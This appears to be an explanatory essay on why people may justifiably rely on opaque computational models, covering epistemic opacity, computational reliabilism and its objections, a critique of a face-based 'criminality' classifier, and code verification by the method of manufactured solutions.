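# How verification, validation, robustness tests, track record and expert control justify reliance on opaque computational models

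## What an opaque computational model is and what could justify relying on it

A computational model is a program that calculates how a real system behaves, such as how air flows over a wing, how the climate will change over the next century, or what shape a protein folds into. In a simulation, the program works step by step through equations that scientists took from theory. In a learned model, a training procedure fits the program's parameters to data. Simulations entered science in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and have since spread through the natural sciences, the social sciences and engineering. Many computational models are opaque, meaning that the people who use them do not know, and often cannot check, all the steps that lead to a result. Engineers and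 scientists still rely on these models, and if that reliance is justified, something other than inspecting the steps must justify it.

### An engine inlet in three billion cells

Some aircraft have engines buried in the body that draw air through an S-shaped duct called a serpentine diffuser. The bends can make the flow break away from the duct's walls (separation). The air then reaches the engine at a lower and less even pressure, and the engine may run badly. In *Predictions of flow distortions inside a serpentine diffuser from large-eddy simulations*, Agrawal, Winkler and colleagues (2025) simulated such a duct, which Georgia Tech had already tested in the lab. The team, from Stanford University, Boeing and the software company Cadence, mainly wanted two numbers. Pressure recovery is the fraction of the incoming air's total pressure that remains at the engine face. Distortion measures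 how unevenly the pressure varies around that face. To calculate distortion, the team took 40 probe points arranged in five rings, worked out how far the low-pressure stretch of each ring fell below the ring's average, and combined the results.

The simulation divides the duct into small cells and stores five values for each: density, energy and three components of momentum. The solver updates these values repeatedly, moving the flow forward by a tiny fraction of a second each time. The finest of the team's five grids had three billion cells, so each update produced fifteen billion new numbers, each the result of many additions and multiplications. A person checking one number per second without stopping would need about 475 years to check a single update, and the whole run took a long series of updates to cover 30 milliseconds of flow.

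At the highest of three air speeds, the simulation on the finest grid gave an average distortion of 0.037, compared with 0.038 in the laboratory. Its pressure recovery was within 0.3% of the measured value. Nobody on the team could have confirmed either computed result by following the arithmetic.

### Opacity, access and surveyability

The standard definition of epistemic opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) treats it as a relation between a process, a person X and a time t. The process is opaque to X if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements", which are, roughly, the steps that matter to whether the result is justified. Because the definition mentions a person and a time, a process can stop being opaque to someone, as when a student learns to follow a short program.

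Humphreys' stronger notion is essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to an agent X if it is "impossible, given the nature of X, for X to know" all the relevant elements of the process. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are like this for humans, and that this is new because scientists before the 1940s could not automate the route from a theory to its applications so thoroughly that parts of it became inaccessible to them. Large collaborations had already produced results that no single member fully understood, but their members could divide the checking. Dividing the checking barely helps with the inlet problem, since a thousand checkers would still need almost six months per update.

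Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, consider how strongly to read "impossible". Logical impossibility is too demanding, because the idea of somebody checking every step involves no contradiction, so nothing would count as essentially opaque. Physical impossibility depends on which physical theory one adopts. They settle for a common-sense reading on which X is a human being with finite time, finite space and a finite mind. By that standard, the inlet simulation is essentially opaque to everyone.

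Durán and Formanek also analyse what it means to "know" the steps of a computation. They treat a computation as a kind of argument, with the result as its conclusion, and point out that a person can fail to know its steps in two ways. The person may lack access to them, because the computer generates and discards them too fast or because there are too many to remember. Or the person may have every step stored on a disk but be unable to survey them, meaning check them all against the rules in the time available. The idea of surveyability comes from the philosophy of mathematics, where it came up in arguments over the four-colour theorem, whose proof relied on a computer to examine more than a thousand configurations.

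The difference matters in practice because engineers can often get access to the steps without being able to survey them. With enough storage, they could make the solver write out every intermediate value, but surveying the steps would still take 475 years. Logs and open code help people look into a suspicious spot, but they do not turn an essentially opaque process into a checked one. Durán and Formanek's final wording calls a process opaque when the person lacks access and cannot survey the steps. Read literally, that would make a fully logged simulation transparent, but their argument needs only one of the two failures. At the other extreme, they describe a "hello world" program in machine code, run by someone who knows the processor's circuits. That person can justify every step, so the program is not opaque to them.

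What counts as a "step" is less clear. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, raises a dilemma for Humphreys. If a simulation is described coarsely, as one operation that approximately solves some equations, a scientist can easily know its outcome. If it is described finely, as a vast number of individual additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart grants that surveyability avoids this problem, since nobody can check the whole computation by hand, however it is divided into steps.

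His other complaint goes further. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every calculation in a simulation. She may still not see why it gave the result it did, or what would have happened under a different assumption. For example, one run of a British climate model gave a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist could know that the computer calculated this figure correctly without knowing how it would change if the model treated clouds differently. Beisbart therefore calls a method opaque to the degree that scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

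The narrower notion seems more urgent for reliance. Susan could justifiably use her figure as long as the equations suited the case. Her lack of understanding would become a problem when conditions changed and she had to judge whether the result still held.

### Where opacity comes from

The inlet simulation is opaque mostly because it runs so many steps so quickly. Large programs add a different difficulty, because no single person wrote or understands all of the code. The inlet team ran a commercial solver, charLES, with a treatment of small eddies published in 2022 and one of the flow near walls published in 2024. Beisbart reports that the philosopher Cyrille Imbert counts this as a separate kind of opacity, since expertise in one field is not enough to understand a simulation that specialists from several fields put together. Testing cannot fully make up for it. John Symons and Jack Horner,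 whom Durán and Formanek cite, argue that nobody could test every path through a piece of software on any human timescale. A program with sixty independent yes-or-no branches has 2<sup>60</sup> paths, or about a billion billion, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 36,000 years.

Julian Newman thinks philosophers have made too much of opacity, which he sees as a symptom of bad software engineering. He argues that well-designed modular code lets people find and fix errors. Durán and Formanek answer that modular design itself works by hiding information, since a programmer uses a module without looking inside it. Newman is probably right about opacity caused by muddled code, because a person can read a clean module. But good design doesn't remove the opacity that comes from the volume of computation, such as fifteen billion numbers per update.

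Learned models are opaque for another reason, which Buijsman and Durán (2024) describe in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and numbers called weights set how much each unit's output contributes to the input of a unit in the next layer. Training adjusts the weights automatically. A typical model has millions of them, and the largest have trillions. Humphreys had already allowed for something like this in his 2004 book, *Extending Ourselves*. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions two causes of opacity: processes too fast to follow, and the absence of any explicit algorithm that links inputs to outputs.

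In a flow solver, a variable stands for a physical quantity such as pressure, and an engineer can check whether a line of code matches a term in an equation. A neural network's weights have no such counterpart, except in neuroscience, where artificial neurons may stand for real ones. Even confirming every multiplication in the network would give no reason to think that the weights were the right ones.

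Buijsman and Durán discuss a network that climate researchers trained to replace part of a climate model. It was highly accurate on its test data but failed once sea-surface temperatures rose more than 4 kelvin, beyond the range of its training. They cite the philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh, who attributes the failure to the network's lack of any representation of physical processes. The protein-folding model AlphaFold 2 also lacks such a representation, yet it does very well. One explanation is that the library of known single-domain protein structures was already essentially complete, so few proteins have structures very different from those in it.

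What people can do about a model's opacity depends on its source. Education can fix opacity that comes from a lack of skill, and better engineering can fix opacity that comes from bad practice. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, notes that most accounts trace opacity to some limitation of the people involved, but argues that some opacity in simulation and machine learning does not come from those people at all.

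### From the physical system to the decision

The uncheckable arithmetic sits in the middle of a longer chain. It starts with a physical system and ends with somebody's decision, and error can enter at every link. For the inlet the links are these:

1. From the duct to equations. The team started from the Navier–Stokes equations, which express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in a moving fluid. Computing every eddy would cost far too much, so they computed the large ones and used approximate formulas for the small ones and for the thin layer of air along the walls. The formulas may be wrong, and so may the measured pressures and flow rates that the team fed in.
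2. From equations to discretized equations. A computer cannot handle a continuous field, so the solver replaces derivatives with differences between neighbouring cells. This can change the physics. At the highest speed, separation on the bottom wall appeared only on the two finest grids, and pressure recovery fell from 0.961 on the middle grid to 0.951 on the finest.
3. From discretized equations to code. A programmer may get a sign wrong or apply a condition at the wrong boundary.
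4. From code to a computed result. Computers round numbers, and a run may end too early. The finest run covered 30 milliseconds, while the laboratory recorded about 5 seconds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a different compiler or machine can produce different output from the same algorithm.
5. From the result to a decision. Somebody filters and interprets the output and then acts on it, perhaps for a purpose or under conditions that nobody had in mind when building the model.

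The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) gives definitions of the checks on this chain that engineers widely share. Verification determines how accurately a program solves the equations of the mathematical model, which covers links 2 to 4. One part, code verification, tests whether the program implements its numerical method correctly, using problems with known solutions. Passing many such tests does not prove that a complex code has no mistakes. The other part, solution verification, estimates the numerical error in a particular computed result. A learned model usually has no governing equations to solve, so verifying one means checking that the program meets a stated specification.

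Validation compares a model's results with measurements to determine how well the model represents the real system for a stated use. Some philosophers dislike the word because they think it invites overconfidence. A program can pass verification and still fail validation. As the grid gets finer, a computed value should settle on a limit, but the NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, warns that this limit may still differ from the true physical value.

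Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits known data, which modellers do when neither theory nor earlier measurement supplies the values. On a graph, calibration can look just like validation, with a computed curve running through measured points. But if modellers adjusted the parameters to produce that fit, it is not independent evidence that the model is right.

All of these checks concern a quantity of interest, the particular output on which a decision depends. The National Research Council insists on this because one model can be accurate for one output and poor for another. For example, a mechanical part's maximum stress may be much more uncertain than its average stress. The same was true of the inlet, where Agrawal and colleagues' simulations matched the average distortion to within the experimental error but underestimated the maximum distortion at all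 three speeds. They suspect this is partly because the simulated run was short, since in the experiment the running maximum changed only once or twice a second. An engineer could use these results to assess average performance but should not rely on them for brief peaks, at least without a correction.

The context of use is broader and includes the question the model is to answer, the conditions, and how much the decision will depend on the answer. It determines how accurate the model must be. An error of 3% might not matter to someone comparing two early sketches of a duct but matter a great deal to someone about to skip a physical test.

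Verification and validation are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Eric Winsberg's objection that modellers choose equations partly because a computer can handle them, and sometimes so that flaws in the equations offset flaws in the discretization. The combination may then work even though neither part is right on its own. The inlet study may offer an example. When the team used an older pair of formulas for small eddies and walls, the coarsest grid matched the measured wall pressures better than the next three finer grids did, probably because errors happened to cancel. Someone who had run only the coarsest grid would have seen a good match and no sign of a problem.

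### Evidence in place of inspection

Durán and Formanek's answer to opacity is computational reliabilism, the view that belief in a computed result is justified when a reliable process produced it. Evidence of reliability has to come from outside the unreadable steps, and different kinds of evidence bear on different links in the chain from equations to decision. Problems with known answers test the code, and finer grids reveal discretization error. A machine-checked proof can establish that a program meets its specification for every input the proof covers, but not that the specification suits the world. Comparison with experiment tests the whole chain from equations to result, but only under the conditions measured. A blind prediction does the same and also prevents anyone from tuning the model to the answer. Varying a model's assumptions, or comparing it with differently built models,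 shows which results depend on particular equations or inputs. A record of past use can also test the last link, from result to decision, if people kept track of what they decided and how it turned out. Expert judgement matters most where there is least to compute, in choosing the equations and in deciding whether the result answers the question.

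## Philosophical arguments for trusting a process nobody can inspect

Tests, comparisons and past results are not part of the computation that produces a given output, so using them to justify belief in that output requires an argument. Computational reliabilism takes this argument from a general theory of justified belief that the American philosopher Alvin Goldman published in 1979.

### From Goldman's theory to computed results

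Goldman's theory, process reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer need not understand the process. Most people can recognise a friend's face without knowing how they do it. On Goldman's view, they are still justified in believing that their friend has walked in, because this kind of recognition is usually right.

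One success does not make a process reliable. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso raises the chance that the next cup will be good if the machine is reliable, but not if a poor machine happened to make it. Under the theory, a reliable process can still fail occasionally, just as a reliable machine may spoil a cup now and then.

Durán and Formanek put a computer simulation in the place of the machine. Set out in steps, their argument is:

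1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. A simulation is a reliable process if most of its results are trustworthy.
3. A process can be reliable even if nobody can survey its steps.
4. People can gather evidence that a simulation is reliable without surveying its steps.
5. So people can be justified in believing the results of a simulation that is essentially opaque to them.

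Most of the dispute is about what evidence people can gather and how much it proves, but what exactly they believe also matters. An engineer who thinks the distortion in the S-shaped inlet is exactly 0.037 is almost certainly wrong, while one who thinks it is within 5% of 0.037 is probably right. Durán and Formanek allow for this by counting "the results are accurate for their intended use" among the beliefs a simulation can justify.

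### Reasons for trusting the checks

On Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified even if the believer has no reason to think that the process that produced it is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this standard is too weak for science. An engineer who had tested her solver would be no better justified than one who happened to buy a good solver and never tested it. The theory would also not explain why scientists put so much work into verification and validation, or why some checks are better than others.

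They therefore apply Goldman's rule to the result but not to the checks. The engineer doesn't need to justify each of the solver's steps. But if she relies on a comparison between grids to show that the numerical error is small, she must be able to say why such comparisons reveal error. Philosophers call this demand for a justified method the JJ principle.

The things a modeller relies on may be opaque programs too. Durán and Formanek mention Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated households move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Another program supplies the model's random starting arrangement. If that program's numbers are not random, nobody should trust the resulting neighbourhoods, however good the rest of the code is. So the modeller needs a reason to trust the random number generator, then a reason to trust whatever test she ran on the generator, and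 so on. In a footnote, Durán and Formanek ask where this chain ends and reply, "Unfortunately, we cannot answer this question here."

In practice, some chains do end. A code test may compare the program's output with a mathematician's two-page solution, which other people can survey. A comparison with a wind tunnel may lead back to pressure gauges that a technician can calibrate by hand. Other chains lead only to more software, as when one program processes the measurements that engineers use to test another. The regress is therefore less worrying for some models than for others, but Durán and Formanek offer no general rule for deciding when a chain has gone far enough.

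One argument is that people may trust some sources without having reasons. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that a person who understands what somebody tells them is entitled to accept it unless there are stronger reasons not to. An entitlement, in this sense, is a warrant that people have even if they cannot give an argument for it. Burge makes a similar claim about memory. A mathematician near the end of a long proof doesn't prove the earlier lines again, because memory preserves what she has already established. Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms have drawn on Burge's account to defend knowledge based on computer simulations. If a computer only carries content from the equations to the result, as memory does from one line of a proof to the next, then scientists might be entitled to accept its output by default.

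John Symons and Ramón Alvarado argue in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation* (2019) that everyday standards of trust are not enough for simulations, because scientific investigation has stricter norms. They argue that trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory.

The inlet study supports them. The size of the solver's cells affected whether the air separated from the bottom wall, so the solver did more than carry content from the Navier–Stokes equations to an answer. Burge's entitlement also lapses when there is a strong enough reason for doubt, and anyone who works with large programs always has one, because such programs usually contain mistakes. It is hard to see how default trust could extend to a new simulation of a new duct, even if it may be fine for somebody adding up a bill on a pocket calculator.

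### Four sources of reliability and three types of indicator

Durán and Formanek name four sources from which the reasons can come:

- verification and validation;
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that persist across a varied set of models;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, from which modellers learn which techniques to keep;
- expert knowledge, which guides the choice of assumptions and sets the range within which a result looks plausible.

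Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with two epidemic models for Italy, which Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared. One simulated individual people and their contacts, and the other simulated whole local populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second had 5% to 10% more of the population falling ill. Durán and Formanek conclude that researchers are justified in believing the timing. That seems a little hasty, because both models used the same initial and boundary conditions, and their agreement is no evidence that those conditions were right.

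The four sources of reliability are not equally strong. Durán and Formanek rate verification and validation above expert knowledge, because mathematics backs these methods and experts can be idiosyncratic. Yet they also say expert knowledge matters more in climate science, where data for validation are scarce. So a field with enormous consequences has to rely heavily on a source they call rather weak. They say they cannot measure how much reliability each source adds.

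Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to learned models and sorts the evidence again, this time into three types of reliability indicator:

- Technical performance covers accuracy and error rates, and also how people collected the data, chose the model's architecture and tested it on unfamiliar inputs. Verification, validation and the history of implementations belong here.
- Computer-based scientific practice covers whether the developers built accepted concepts, theories and causal relationships into the model. Expert knowledge belongs here.
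- The social construction of reliability covers what happens when other scientists debate the output, try to replicate it and decide whether to accept it.

Durán also adjusts the meaning of "reliable" to require more than a good record. The model must have a propensity to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet.

A drug search shows why Durán wants all three types. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used a system from BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might help. The system links diseases, genes and drugs in a large graph built from research papers and biomedical data. It picked out baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. Durán considers the system technically sound and well grounded in biology. But another group of doctors objected that baricitinib also weakens the body's antiviral defences and could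 leave some patients open to infections such as herpes. The original team largely agreed but continued to study the drug. This concern emerged through scientific debate, and a better accuracy score would not have revealed it.

Durán admits that indicators may conflict, and leaves open how to rank or weigh them. An engineer can therefore use the list to decide where to look for evidence, but not to judge whether she has found enough.

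### A face classifier with high accuracy

Durán's main example of misplaced confidence is a learned model that sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, its makers, Wu and Zhang (2016), defend it against widespread criticism and describe how they built it. They collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or visible scars. Of these, 730 showed convicted criminals or wanted suspects, and 1,126 showed men they took to be non-criminals. They trained four kinds of classifier, and a neural network did best. They trained on nine-tenths of the photographs and tested on the rest, then repeated this with a different tenth held out until every photograph had been used for testing.

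The network classified 89.51% of the photographs correctly, whereas calling every man in the sample a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time. Durán gives the network's accuracy as about 95%, but that figure is the area under the curve, which was 0.954. It means that the network would score a randomly chosen criminal's photograph higher than a randomly chosen non-criminal's about 95% of the time.

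Wu and Zhang also added random noise to the photographs to mask any traces of particular cameras. The network's accuracy fell to 76.88% at the highest noise level, which is still well above chance. When they retrained the classifiers on randomly labelled photographs, average accuracy dropped to 48%. They took this to show that the classifiers had not overfitted, meaning that they had not just memorised quirks of the training photographs. This inference is weak, because no method, overfitted or not, can predict random labels for photographs it has not seen.

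The bigger problem was the source of the photographs. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, point out that all the criminals' photographs came from police sources and all the others from the internet. Any consistent difference between the two sources would let the network label the faces correctly without learning anything about criminals. According to Wu and Zhang's reply, the criminals' photographs were ordinary government portraits, while organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had taken most of the others for their websites. Wu and Zhang's students and colleagues looked at composite faces from the two groups and found the non-criminals somewhat more relaxed, as people may well be in a picture for a company website.

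Bowyer and colleagues then ran a demonstration. They labelled 1,721 police mugshots from one collection as criminal and 1,721 faces from a collection of everyday photographs as non-criminal, and trained a simple classifier on 60% of the images. It was 95.86% accurate on the remaining 40%. Next they gave it 689 portraits from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it classified 63% of them as criminal.

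The demonstration shows that a classifier can score above 95% on held-out photographs and be useless on photographs from anywhere else. It does not prove what Wu and Zhang's network had learned, because it copied the design of a different study, which used mugshots. But if their network was distinguishing police portraits from website portraits, it did so quite reliably, and that reliability justified no belief about crime.

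Durán instead faults the network for being "just a bunch of data analysis", with no connection to what criminologists, psychologists and lawyers know about crime. The objection has merit, since what counts as a crime varies between places and over time. Bowyer and colleagues make a similar point with a thought experiment about a man who is photographed before he ever thinks of a crime, after he decides to commit one, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. Whoever labels the photographs has to decide which ones show a criminal, but whatever they decide, there is no reason for his face to change when he becomes one.

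But Durán is too generous in treating the network as a technical success that lacked only a scientific basis, because it failed one of Durán's own technical indicators, sound data collection. A missing theory also doesn't always rule out trusting a result. Durán accepts that a drug suggestion from pure data analysis could become credible once researchers had related it to what they know about the disease and run clinical trials.

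Even if the 89.51% accuracy had been genuine, a flag from the network would not have justified believing that a man was a criminal. Wu and Zhang did this calculation themselves, to calm their critics. They assumed that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and that 0.36% of the population are criminals. Among 100,000 men, the network would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and about 6,975 of the 99,640 others, so only 4.39% of the flagged men would be criminals. By Goldman's standard, a police officer who believed the flags would be forming beliefs by an unreliable process, since more than 95% of those beliefs would be false. Wu and Zhang say they strongly oppose any practical use of their method.

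### Objections with workable replies

Newman criticizes badly engineered software, but better engineering would not remove the sheer volume of computation, so computational reliabilism is still needed. Durán still agrees with much of Newman's criticism. The practices Newman recommends, such as test plans and version tracking, can serve as evidence that a program is reliable. Durán only adds that documentation is rarely complete, and that people with no software training, such as the biologists who worked on AlphaFold, also contribute.

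Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that Goldman's theory is about processes that end in beliefs, whereas a program ends in an output that a person has to interpret. Their example is a rescue robot that helps police explore places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. If its screen shows the label "door, 100%", an inexperienced officer may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also maps radiation, but the map is meant for radiation from solid objects and could mislead an officer in a contaminated room. The same output can therefore lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable beliefs in another.

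This is a good objection, but testing the program together with the people who will use it is a straightforward remedy. Durán has since written that the relevant process includes both the algorithm and its context of use, though Schmidt and Blatt note that Durán does not work out the implications.

Goldman gives no figure for how often a process must be right to count as reliable, and Schmidt and Blatt think the answer depends on what is at stake. In a well-known example they use, a man drives past his bank on a Friday, sees a long queue and decides to come back on Saturday, because he remembers that the bank opens then. If a late deposit would cost him a small fine, it seems fair to say that he knows the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, he apparently ought to check the opening hours first. Philosophers call this influence of practical stakes on knowledge "pragmatic encroachment",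 and many reject the idea. They can say that the man knows just as much in both cases but needs to be surer before acting when the stakes are higher. Engineers don't need to settle this dispute, because higher stakes call for better evidence on either view.

Being justified in believing an output is also different from being justified in using it on people. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020), Andrew Smart and colleagues argue that people who adopt machine learning tend to be reliabilists without saying so, and that reliability cannot supply the moral justification some uses require. For those uses, they want robust human procedures around the model's outputs. For example, even if a model could predict very accurately which defendants would miss their court date, a judge who jailed people on that prediction alone would treat them unfairly if they had no chance to respond. Computational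 reliabilism can accept this point without any change because it is a theory about belief, but the point does mean that a reliability score should not be treated as permission to deploy a model.

Inkeri Koskinen's *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024) starts from a common view in the philosophy of science. Members of a large collaboration cannot check each other's work, so they have to trust each other, and it makes sense to trust only people who can answer for what they did. An opaque AI system cannot do this. Koskinen worries that when one collaborator relies on such a system, it is unclear whom the others are trusting for that part of the work.

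Reliabilists can reply that people don't need to trust the system itself if they can trust whoever tested it. Schmidt and Blatt suggest something like this when they ask institutions to certify systems for users who cannot judge them. This answers much of the objection, since a tester can be held responsible for a careless test. But trusting a tester doesn't fully replace trusting a colleague, who could also explain and defend the particular result.

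### Objections that still stand

A system's reliability is the proportion of cases it gets right, so it depends on which cases are counted. Stefan Buijsman makes this point in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (2024), with the example of someone who forms beliefs from the output of an AI system. Such a system may be right on nearly all inputs of a familiar kind but wrong on most possible inputs. Nobody is ever justified in using it if all possible inputs count, but if only familiar ones count, it looks reliable even to someone who uses it on very different inputs. The reliability of the climate network that failed in warmer seas likewise depends on which temperatures one includes.

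An older puzzle, the generality problem, makes things worse. The process behind any belief can be described in many ways, and its reliability depends on the description. On Wu and Zhang's assumptions, someone who accepted all of their network's verdicts about the general population would be right about 93% of the time, because nearly everyone is a non-criminal and the network would usually classify them correctly. Someone who accepted only its "criminal" verdicts would be right 4% of the time. A police officer who believes that a flagged man is a criminal fits both descriptions, and Goldman's definition does not settle which one to use. Other theories have a similar difficulty. The philosopher Timothy Williamson explains knowledge by whether a person is safe from error in similar cases, and Baker-Hytch quotes him conceding that he too must say how similar the cases have to be.

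Buijsman proposes to count only beliefs with relevantly similar content, formed from inputs similar to the actual one. The restriction on content handles the case of the police officer, because only beliefs that someone is a criminal would count. Similarity of inputs is harder to judge. For a duct, engineers can at least measure how far a new air speed is from the ones they tested. For photographs, it is much less clear what to measure, since a surgical mask may barely affect whether a friend recognizes someone but cause a recognition program to fail. Durán's definition of reliability refers to "an appropriate range of cases" but doesn't include a way to find that range.

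Humphreys doubts that a proportion is the right measure because of what he calls statistically insignificant but serious errors. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) illustrates the problem with a program that identifies crime suspects from their faces. If the program names the right person 9,999 times in 10,000 and an innocent person once, the mistake barely changes its success rate. Humphreys thinks such an error can still be bad enough for people to stop regarding the program as a source of knowledge.

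Durán replies with four conditions under which people may keep, suspend or revise their confidence after such an error:

- They may put the error down to bad luck if it was random. If it comes back when they run the program again under similar conditions, it is probably systematic.
- If circumstances have changed, they should suspend judgement and need not abandon the program for good. A face recognition program that struggles when people start wearing masks may still be reliable for bare faces.
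- If they discover a better indicator of reliability than the one they were using, they must switch to it, even if the program then looks worse.
- If they had overlooked a whole kind of evidence, debate among the people concerned can override the earlier assessment. Durán's example is NarxCare, a system that wrongly flagged a patient as a drug user because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Doctors could have caught the mistake by checking her medical history.

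This advice is sensible, but most of it helps only after somebody has noticed a serious error. Rerunning the program can show that an error is systematic, but not how many other inputs would trigger it. Sometimes a second run is impossible, as a reviewer of Durán's paper objected about the rocket Ariane 5. Ordinary testing does not help much with rare errors either. To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in 10,000 cases, engineers would need to run about 30,000 independent tests that resemble real use, with no failures.

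Durán asks whether the conditions cover every such error and answers, "Probably not." Durán also suspects that Humphreys expects more certainty than any theory of knowledge could provide, and fairly points out that a serious error for one group of patients need not make a system unreliable for everyone else. But Durán accepts Humphreys' main point, that reliability depends on the quality of outputs as well as their number. A single success rate is therefore not enough to decide whether to rely on a model, and nobody has yet said how to weigh a rare disaster against thousands of correct answers.

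Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, names three further difficulties. One is how warrant passes from an indicator, such as a test or an expert's approval, to a particular output. Durán says that indicators either have a property that confers reliability or serve as a means of conferring it, but does not elaborate. It would be simpler to treat indicators purely as evidence. A programmer may fix a mistake that a test revealed, but the test itself does not make the solver accurate. If indicators are only evidence, warrant does not have to pass from the test to the output. Someone must still show how strongly a given test supports a given output, and computational reliabilism has no method for that.

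Alvarado also argues that an artefact's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. Durán's favourite comparison, with the microscope, seems to support this. Durán says people trust a microscope partly because its makers applied the laws of optics in designing it, which is a fact about its internals. Schmidt and Blatt agree with Alvarado. They want developers to give certifiers a "construction model", which lists a system's main parts, how they interact, the important design choices and the problems that the developers foresee. Certifiers would then examine the system's internals, though in far less detail than if they surveyed every step.

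The remaining difficulty is that people who know little about how a model works may not know what kinds of mistake to expect from it. Durán's 2026 chapter mentions Alvarado's critique in a footnote but does not answer it. For example, the face classifiers' accuracy on held-out photographs would have looked the same whether they had learned something about faces or about where the pictures came from. Bowyer and colleagues could expose the problem without looking inside the classifiers, by using photographs from a third collection, but they knew to try this because they had looked at how the earlier researchers assembled their data.

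## Testing a program against known answers and finer grids

Nobody knows the exact flow through the serpentine inlet, so to find mistakes in a flow solver, engineers can test it on a problem whose exact answer they do know. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, ranks four ways to judge the result. In the weakest, an expert judges whether the output looks right. The second is to calculate the error and check that it is small. The third is to check that the error shrinks as the grid gets finer, and the strictest is to check that it shrinks as fast as theory predicts.

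Theory can predict this because, on a fine enough grid, the error is roughly C × h<sup>p</sup>, where h is the width of a cell, C is a constant and p is the method's order of accuracy. With a second-order method (p = 2), halving the width of the cells cuts the error to a quarter. Mathematicians work out the theoretical order from the method's formulas. Testers calculate the observed order from the errors on two grids, where r is the ratio of the cell widths:

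p = ln(coarse-grid error ÷ fine-grid error) ÷ ln r

The rate at which the error shrinks on finer grids can reveal a programming mistake. Solvers constantly estimate slopes from values at grid points. The slope of sin x at x = 1, for example, is 0.5403. A centred formula, which uses the neighbouring points on both sides, is off by 0.0036 when the points are 0.2 apart and by 0.0009 when they are 0.1 apart. The error falls fourfold, as it should for a second-order formula. If a programmer uses a one-sided formula by mistake, the errors are 0.087 and 0.043. The error only halves, which exposes the mistake even though an error of 0.043 by itself might be blamed on a coarse grid.

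Testers who check only whether an answer is close enough can miss a code mistake whose effect on the output stays within the accepted tolerance. *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software* calls this the tolerance problem.

### Choosing the answer first

Textbook problems with exact answers are mostly too simple to test a whole program. In Couette flow, for example, fluid fills the gap between a fixed plate and a moving one, and its speed increases linearly from the first to the second. The viscous term in the equations depends on the curvature of this speed profile, which is zero everywhere, so a program with a viscosity ten times too large would still get the right answer.

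The method of manufactured solutions avoids this by starting from the answer. Patrick Roache and Stanly Steinberg proposed it in 1984. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, works it through on Burgers' equation, a one-line stand-in for the equations of fluid flow:

u<sub>t</sub> + u u<sub>x</sub> − α u<sub>xx</sub> = 0

Here u is the speed of the fluid at position x and time t, the subscripts mean rates of change, and α is the viscosity. The steps are:

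1. Choose a solution. Roache picks U = A + sin(x − Ct), a sine wave that travels at speed C. It does not solve Burgers' equation, and it need not be physically possible.
2. Put U into the left-hand side of the equation. The result is not zero but Q = −C cos(x − Ct) + [A + sin(x − Ct)] cos(x − Ct) + α sin(x − Ct).
3. Put Q, called the source term, on the right-hand side in place of the zero. The wave is now an exact solution of the modified equation.
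4. Give the program the source term, along with starting and boundary values taken from U, and run it on a series of finer and finer grids.
5. Subtract U from each result to get the error, calculate the observed order and compare it with the theoretical one.

If the programmer had accidentally doubled the viscosity, the program would solve a different equation, and U would not be its solution. As the grid was refined, the error would shrink at first and then level off, and the observed order would drop towards zero.

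The source term comes from the written equation and not from the program, so the procedure isn't circular, though Roache admits it can look that way. The program has to reproduce a wave that somebody chose without looking at the code. Because the source term comes from Burgers' equation, the test cannot show that this was the right equation to solve.

Roy describes such a test on two flow solvers, Premo and Wind, with five regular square grids from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. Both solvers were second-order, as expected, though Wind's observed order was slightly above two. Roy calls them verified only "for the options examined", and this caution was justified. Bond, Ober and colleagues (2007), in *Use of a Manufactured Solution for Verifying CFD Flux Schemes and BCs*, tested Premo at Sandia National Laboratories with a more demanding solution and several kinds of boundary. They found an indexing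 error, several faults in how the program divided work among processors, and weak treatments of walls and outflows. After setting up the tests, they could check 24 versions of a new numerical scheme in a week.

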